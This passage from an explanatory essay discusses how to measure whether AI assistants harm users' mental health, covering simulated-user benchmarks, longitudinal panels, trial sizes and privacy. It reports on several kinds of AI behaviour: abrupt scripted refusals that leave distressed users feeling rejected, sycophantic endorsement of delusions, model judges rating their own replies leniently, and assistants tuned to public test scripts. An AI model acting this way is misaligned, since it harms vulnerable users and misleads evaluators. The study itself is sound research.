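Steenstra and Bickmore (2025) interviewed ten psychology professionals and a malpractice lawyer for *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*. Participants said that harm may become apparent only later, as the client broods on what happened. They also said that therapy can involve necessary discomfort, so a simulated patient who feels worse after a session hasn't necessarily been harmed.

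### Short conversations, friendly judges and public scripts

A ten-turn test is shorter than one of Dana's evening conversations. At the rate in the earlier example, ten turns would add about 0.17 points to her OQ-45 score, far too little to measure. VERA-MH allows up to 30 turns but starts each conversation from scratch, so it can't detect a problem that develops over several nights. For this reason, Morrin and colleagues want researchers to check short tests against much longer conversations.

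Simulated users don't always behave as instructed, either. Bentley and colleagues found that clinicians' ratings of how openly a simulated user discussed suicidal thoughts matched the instructions only 37 percent of the time. This matters because people who hint are harder to help. The clinicians rated the realism of the users' way of communicating 2.9 out of 5 on average, and some found it repetitive. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study were more favourable and thought that 44 percent of exchanges read as genuine. But they saw one exchange at a time, so they couldn't notice repetition across several.

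Model judges can favour their own writing. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had four of the tested models act as judges, each rated its own replies more leniently than the other judges did. In a separate check, GPT-5 replaced the Claude models that had played the user and judged the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9, though it remained the lowest.

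A bias that all the judges share would be harder to find. If training has made them all favor warm, accommodating replies, they could agree closely and all approve of Dana's assistant. The overall scores from SIM-VAIL's two main judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, correlated at 0.91, but that can't rule out a shared bias.

Companies can also train on published tests. The psychosis-bench scripts are public, so an assistant could learn to handle those 16 stories without improving in other conversations. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, so memorising them is less useful, but its 100 personas are public and fixed. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a company could tune its assistant to the personas or publish only its best results.

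Even if nobody cheats, a test that only penalises dangerous replies can reward an assistant for ending the conversation whenever suicide comes up. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a therapist walking out when a session becomes difficult. Ending therapy early is associated with worse outcomes, and people who contact crisis lines often improve while someone stays with them. VERA-MH partly avoids this problem by requiring the assistant to ask about risk and guide the user to human help.

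### Why researchers use them anyway

Simulated tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new version of an assistant. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one assistant in 200 conversations costs about $220. The three-week trial of sycophancy needed well over a thousand people, and the company may have replaced the model by the time such a trial ends.

Simulated users also let researchers test situations that would be unethical to create with real people, such as assigning suicidal people to an untested assistant. Weilnhammer's team also returned its simulated users to turn 6 and tried a different reply, which researchers can't do even with healthy volunteers.

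The results can also help engineers find a fault. In each area, VERA-MH records the first question on which an assistant failed, such as whether it gave a crisis number. Engineers would learn much less from a fall in users' average satisfaction.

There is also some reason to trust the broad comparisons. Psychosis-bench and SIM-VAIL both ranked a Claude Sonnet model first and GPT-5 second, even though they used different judges and different kinds of simulated user. Psychosis-bench used a small OpenAI model as its judge, while SIM-VAIL mainly used Claude models. If the scores had mainly reflected a bias toward models from the judge's own company, the OpenAI judge should have put GPT-5 first.

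These tests are more informative when an assistant fails. An assistant that endorses a simulated user's delusion will probably endorse some real ones, and its makers can fix that before release. But one that passes may still harm people in ways the simulated users weren't designed to reveal. To learn how well the scores predict harm, researchers would have to compare them with what happens to the people who use the assistants.

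## Tracking users instead of rating replies

A company could find out what happens to the people who use its assistant by adapting the procedure Lambert's group used in clinics. The company would measure people at the start and at intervals afterwards, decide beforehand how large a change counts as getting worse, compare them with similar people, and respond when someone does badly. Every step is harder with an assistant, largely because a therapy client has agreed to treatment for a problem, while a user has usually just typed a question.

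| Step | With a therapist | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting measure | A questionnaire before the first session | No intake; the first message may be about a recipe |
| Repeated measures | A questionnaire before each session | Users come at any hour, leave without notice and may use several assistants |
| Rule for worsening | A 14-point rise on the OQ-45, or a score well above the expected curve | No agreed questionnaire or expected curve |
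| Comparison group | A waiting list or usual care | Another version of the assistant, or a period without AI |
| Alert | Goes to the therapist | No human helper to receive it |
| Response | Therapist and client review the treatment | The assistant changes its replies, suggests human help or refuses to go on |

### Starting scores and later ones

Few conversations resemble therapy. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that Anthropic examined a million conversations with Claude and found that users asked for personal advice in about 6 percent of them. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of those conversations, and relationships made up 12 percent. Someone who wants a recipe won't first answer 45 questions about their distress. A company could instead invite a random sample of users to join a panel, explain what data it will collect, and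 send those who agree a short questionnaire on fixed dates.

Anthropic has started something close to this. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), it asked Claude users about their life satisfaction, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships, and matched their answers to records of how they used Claude. It surveyed 2,192 people in March, and 624 of them (28 percent) responded again in September, according to *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026). Only the capabilities score fell, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale overall and by three times as much among 18- to 24-year-olds. Anthropic said that rising use of Claude didn't explain the decline, and that the timing may have contributed, since many young people start a course or a job in September.

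As in the trials, a small average change could hide larger losses in a few people, so counting those who got reliably worse would help. Anthropic also wrote its own questions, which makes its scores hard to compare with anyone else's. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, said using validated measures would have been fairly easy.

Most panel members have already used the assistant for some time when they get their first scores. If Dana had joined on her thirtieth night, half of her 15-point rise would already have happened. Her score would then have risen by only 7 or 8 points, and the usual rule would have counted her as unchanged.

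Tracking users is easier to start in a mental health app, because people sign up for help. Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed users of Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, through their first four weeks. People who used Ash on more days were functioning slightly better in week four, after adjusting for how well they were functioning at the start. But usage accounted for at most about 2 percent of the variation, and people may have kept using Ash because they felt better.

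Later questionnaires should arrive on fixed dates rather than when someone opens the assistant. Dana opened hers just after quarrels, so a questionnaire shown then would have recorded her worst hour of the day. Fixed dates also keep people in the study after they stop using the product. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had given up chatbots, and the main analysis included them. A panel would also have to ask about other assistants. If a company's safeguards annoyed Dana and she moved to a competitor, her usage would fall to zero and she might appear to have recovered.

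### A rule for getting worse

The reliable change index works for any questionnaire with a known reliability, so this step transfers fairly well. But people will tolerate only a few questions, and short questionnaires are usually less reliable. In the earlier example, lowering the reliability from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the threshold from 8.8 points to 15.2, and many real declines would be smaller than that.

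Repeating the questions can make up for this. If a user answers the same few questions on four days in the first week and four days two months later, averaging each set halves the random error, provided the errors on different days are independent. This lowers the threshold to 7.6 points. Averaging also keeps one bad day from deciding the result.

Lambert's alerts also depended on recovery curves. Most users of a general assistant aren't recovering from anything, and a curve based on a company's own users would hide any harm that affected all of them. A company therefore needs a comparison group even more than a clinic does.

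### Other versions, or no AI at all

Companies already try new models on some of their users before releasing them to everyone. To turn this into a trial of outcomes, a company would randomly assign consenting users to the old or new version, keep them on it for two or three months, and compare how many in each group got worse. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), by OpenAI and researchers at MIT, includes several parts of such a trial. It combines user surveys, three months of usage data from about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, and a randomised trial of different model configurations.

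Comparing two versions of an assistant can't reveal harm that both cause, so some people have to stop using AI assistants altogether. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI.

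Most of these people used AI mainly for productivity, and some said they asked other people for help during the break instead. The evidence on loneliness isn't very strong (p = 0.03 at the end of the break), and participants knew whether they had stopped. People willing to give up AI for two weeks may also depend on it less than Dana did. But the trial shows that researchers can recruit a comparison group without AI, at least for that long.

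### Nine and a half thousand people per group

A trial that counts people who got worse has to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two deterioration rates, p and q, with the usual 5 percent test:

people per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

Suppose 6 percent of people deteriorate with the old version of an assistant and 7 percent with the new one. Detecting that difference would take about 9,500 people in each group (7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0651) / 0.0001).

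| Rise in deterioration | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 6% to 7% | 9,500 |
| From 6% to 8% | 2,550 |
| From 6% to 9% | 1,200 |
| From 6% to 12% | 350 |

None of the trials of assistants had even 9,500 people in total. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 in each of its four groups, roughly enough to detect a doubling. Even a rise of one percentage point among 100 million users would affect another million people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find 19,000 volunteers more easily than any university.

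The company would also need those people to answer the second questionnaire. If only 28 percent did, as in Anthropic's panel, it would have to recruit about 34,000 people per group. Even that wouldn't help if people who got worse were less likely to answer. Suppose 6 percent of people get worse with the old version and 7 percent with the new one. If 24 percent of those who got worse with the new version answered, and 28 percent of everyone else, the company would find rates of 6.0 and 6.1 percent and conclude that the versions were equally safe. Phoning a sample of the people who didn't answer would be more useful than doubling the panel.

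Limiting a trial to the users most likely to be affected can save far more effort. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of deterioration, from 6 to 12 percent, among the 5 percent of users who discuss their troubles with the assistant most nights, and affects nobody else. The overall rate rises only to 6.3 percent, and a trial of all users would need about 100,000 people per group to detect the change. A trial of only the nightly users would need about 350 per group. The company would have to choose them by what they did before the trial, because the new version might change how often people come back.

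### Later ratings, donated transcripts and reports of harm

A less demanding method is to ask users for the same rating again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks for ratings after a conversation with an assistant and again when a related email arrives. Someone who asked about hotels, for example, would rate the advice again when the booking confirmation came.

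Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. They changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it in 32 cases. One participant, relying on an answer from ChatGPT, had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

The study is very small and missed conversations on phones, and 69 percent of the conversations it captured were about homework. A second rating is best at catching mistakes that people discover, so Dana might have rated her evenings just as highly a month later. The repeated questions also made at least one participant more aware of how affirming the assistant was, and this kind of effect makes people in such a study less like other users.

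Outside researchers can work without a company's cooperation if users donate their own records. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT histories, donated them, and filled in a survey that was mainly about how and why they used chatbots. The files can include a list of the replies each person rated. If donors also filled in an outcome measure several times, researchers could check whether the people who got worse had rated their replies well. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) studies depression symptoms alongside histories that include 6,639 conversations about mental health.

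Donors decide what to share, and much of it may be unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated conversations with companion chatbots and kept 145 after removing role-play and very short exchanges. With consent, researchers could also link transcripts to health records, though no group appears to have done this on any scale. Records of prescriptions and hospital visits don't depend on anyone's memory or mood, but they would show nothing about Dana, who never saw a doctor.

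Companies and health services could collect reports of harms that are too rare for a panel to detect, as drug regulators do with suspected side effects. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of mental health harm. The harm most often began between April and September 2025. That could be because of the models people were using then, or because publicity encouraged people to come forward. The researchers want future monitoring to follow cases as they happen and relate them to model releases and updates.

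*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search of the OECD's AI incident monitor that found 8 American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 77 in 2025. The monitor draws on news reports, so some of the rise may reflect growing interest from journalists. Reports like these can make a particular version of an assistant look suspicious, but they don't show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many people were harmed and told no one. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers, which likewise concluded that it remains unclear how common sycophancy is and how it affects users.

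Public bodies and research groups have begun to plan more tracking of users. An expert workshop for the World Health Organization recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). In October 2026, a new coalition of researchers agreed to build shared research infrastructure. Anthropic has run a pilot in which teams at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations, after Anthropic did a privacy review of their plans. But conversations alone don't show how users fared, and none of these projects has yet randomly assigned a large enough group of users to different versions of an assistant and measured their outcomes repeatedly.

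### Who decides what counts as worse

Dana could object to this. She is an adult, she may want sympathy at midnight rather than advice, and she never asked a software company to judge whether her life was going well. People also have good reasons to let others decide for them. Anthropic found that users in potentially disempowering conversations often sought Claude's guidance actively and repeatedly. Some of them may have weighed their options and preferred to defer.

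Training an assistant toward an outcome chosen by the developer could even harm users. If Dana left her partner, she would probably be more distressed two months later, but leaving might still be the right decision. An assistant trained to keep distress scores low could end up talking people out of leaving.

I think this objection is strong against training an assistant to maximise a wellbeing score, but much weaker against measuring outcomes. Many patients happily accept a drug's side effects, but they can do so knowingly only because someone recorded them. Similarly, Dana can't knowingly choose comfort over sleep if nobody has found out that the comfort is harming her sleep. Relying on thumbs ratings isn't neutral either, since the company has then chosen immediate approval as the outcome. *Position*, by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, makes a similar point, arguing that companies should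 offer at least one optional mode designed and tested for users' long-term wellbeing.

One reply to the objection is to let users set the goal. Dana came to the assistant to prepare for a talk with her partner, so the company could ask her after a month whether the talk had happened. That requires no theory of what makes a good life. *Position* also proposes letting users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. Users could still overrule it or switch. The paper concedes that defaults and labels would still steer people. Dana, who liked her assistant as it was, might also never have chosen to be challenged.

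Users' goals can also change gradually. An assistant that helps someone postpone a talk week after week may eventually help her decide that she never wanted it. Asking her whether she met her original goal and whether she still holds it would at least reveal the change.

Another possibility is to ask people later whether they endorse what happened. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this a formal requirement, judging a whole trajectory by whether the person still supports it given their preferences at a chosen later date. The result depends heavily on the date. Allan Brooks believed for weeks that the fate of the world depended on him, so he would presumably have endorsed his conversations at the time and rejected them a few months later.

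The conversations may also have shaped the preferences the person later uses to judge them. Later endorsement, like a thumbs-up, can therefore reveal regret but miss successful persuasion. It can also miss losses that people can't see, as it did with the men from the Cambridge-Somerville study.

The most practical approach is to use several measures and report them separately. A company might ask about the user's own goal, their later opinion, their symptoms, and facts such as sleep and contact with friends. If Dana's distress had risen but she had gone through with the talk and was glad of it, few people would say the assistant had harmed her. Her approval would be less reassuring if her distress had risen, the talk hadn't happened and she had lost touch with her sister.

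Researchers who track more measures will get more chance findings, so they should name the main measures in advance. Developers shouldn't choose these measures by themselves, either. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns against training models on the values of a single group, such as AI researchers in San Francisco.

### Acting on an alert

A panel is the least intrusive kind of alert because a company can use it without intervening in anyone's life. If more people get worse with a new version, engineers can withdraw it for everyone. The company would still need a plan for panel members whose answers suggested they were in danger.

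Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the results. After the study by OpenAI and MIT found worrying patterns among heavy users, safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the suggestion stalled for months, according to Khaleej Times. The company would have had less to argue about if it had agreed beforehand what result would justify a change.

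Alerts about individual users are much harder to justify. If a system were as accurate as Lambert's and 6 percent of users deteriorated, about four in five alerts would be false. Among a million users, nearly 200,000 would receive a message implying that they might be getting worse when they weren't.

A system that had only conversations would probably do worse. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft point out that usage records don't show how things turned out for the user. They therefore built detectors for eight risky assistant behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human relationships or promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence. On a test set labelled by a person, the best detector found about 76 percent of such replies, and 86 percent of its detections were correct. A company could use it to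 compare versions of its assistant or find conversations where these behaviours are frequent. But the detectors could miss a case like Dana's, because her assistant needn't have shown any of the eight behaviours.

Closer tracking also intrudes on privacy. Repeated scores attached to a name amount to a mental health record. Dana's transcripts contain her partner's secrets as well as her own, and her partner hasn't consented. The browser extension that collected later ratings reduced this problem by keeping browsing history on the user's computer and asking permission to share only the period between the two ratings. Even so, three of the eight participants wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. Users who know that sad messages trigger alerts may also stop writing them, much as one Norwegian patient skipped her questionnaires when she felt particularly bad.

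A safeguard can cause iatrogenic harm, meaning that it leaves the user worse off. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, describe one form, which they call abrupt refusal secondary harm. For example, a user confides in an assistant that has been warm for an hour, and a safety rule triggers a scripted refusal with a helpline number. The user may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help from anyone. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids.

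Ni and Yang propose a gradual ending instead. The assistant explains its limits early on. When a rule takes effect, it acknowledges the person's distress, says plainly what it can't do, makes clear that the limit isn't the user's fault, and offers a choice of next steps, such as drafting a message to a friend. The design is based on counselling practice, and they have no trial results for it. Parts of it could work against someone like Dana. One suggested closing line, "When you come back, we can keep building on what's working for you", is kind but also invites her back for another night.

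There is little evidence on how much people suffer when an assistant refuses or changes. The *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report* surveyed users of that model and found that those who relied on it more expected more harm from losing it. But these were predictions, and people attached to the model had the most reason to answer the survey. Participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues became less lonely without AI, but they had agreed to a planned break, which is very different from being refused in the middle of a crisis. Akpinar and colleagues add that blanket suppression can drive people to less restrictive services, where the first company can no longer help them or measure how they are doing.

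An assistant has milder options than refusing when a user declines gradually, as Dana did. *Position* suggests that it could slow the conversation down, point out a pattern such as repeated requests for reassurance, and ask whether the user would like a different kind of help, before recommending outside support. On the thirtieth night, Dana's assistant might have mentioned that she had been preparing for the same talk for a month and asked whether she wanted to ring her sister first, which she might have found either helpful or intrusive.

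A company could test how it responds to alerts in the same way as it tests a new model. It would randomly assign consenting users who triggered an alert to receive either a gentle message or their usual replies, and measure both groups two months later. In the English therapy trial, alerts and training for therapists reduced deterioration among flagged patients from 11.1 to 6.5 percent. To detect an effect that large, the company would need only about 600 flagged users in each group.
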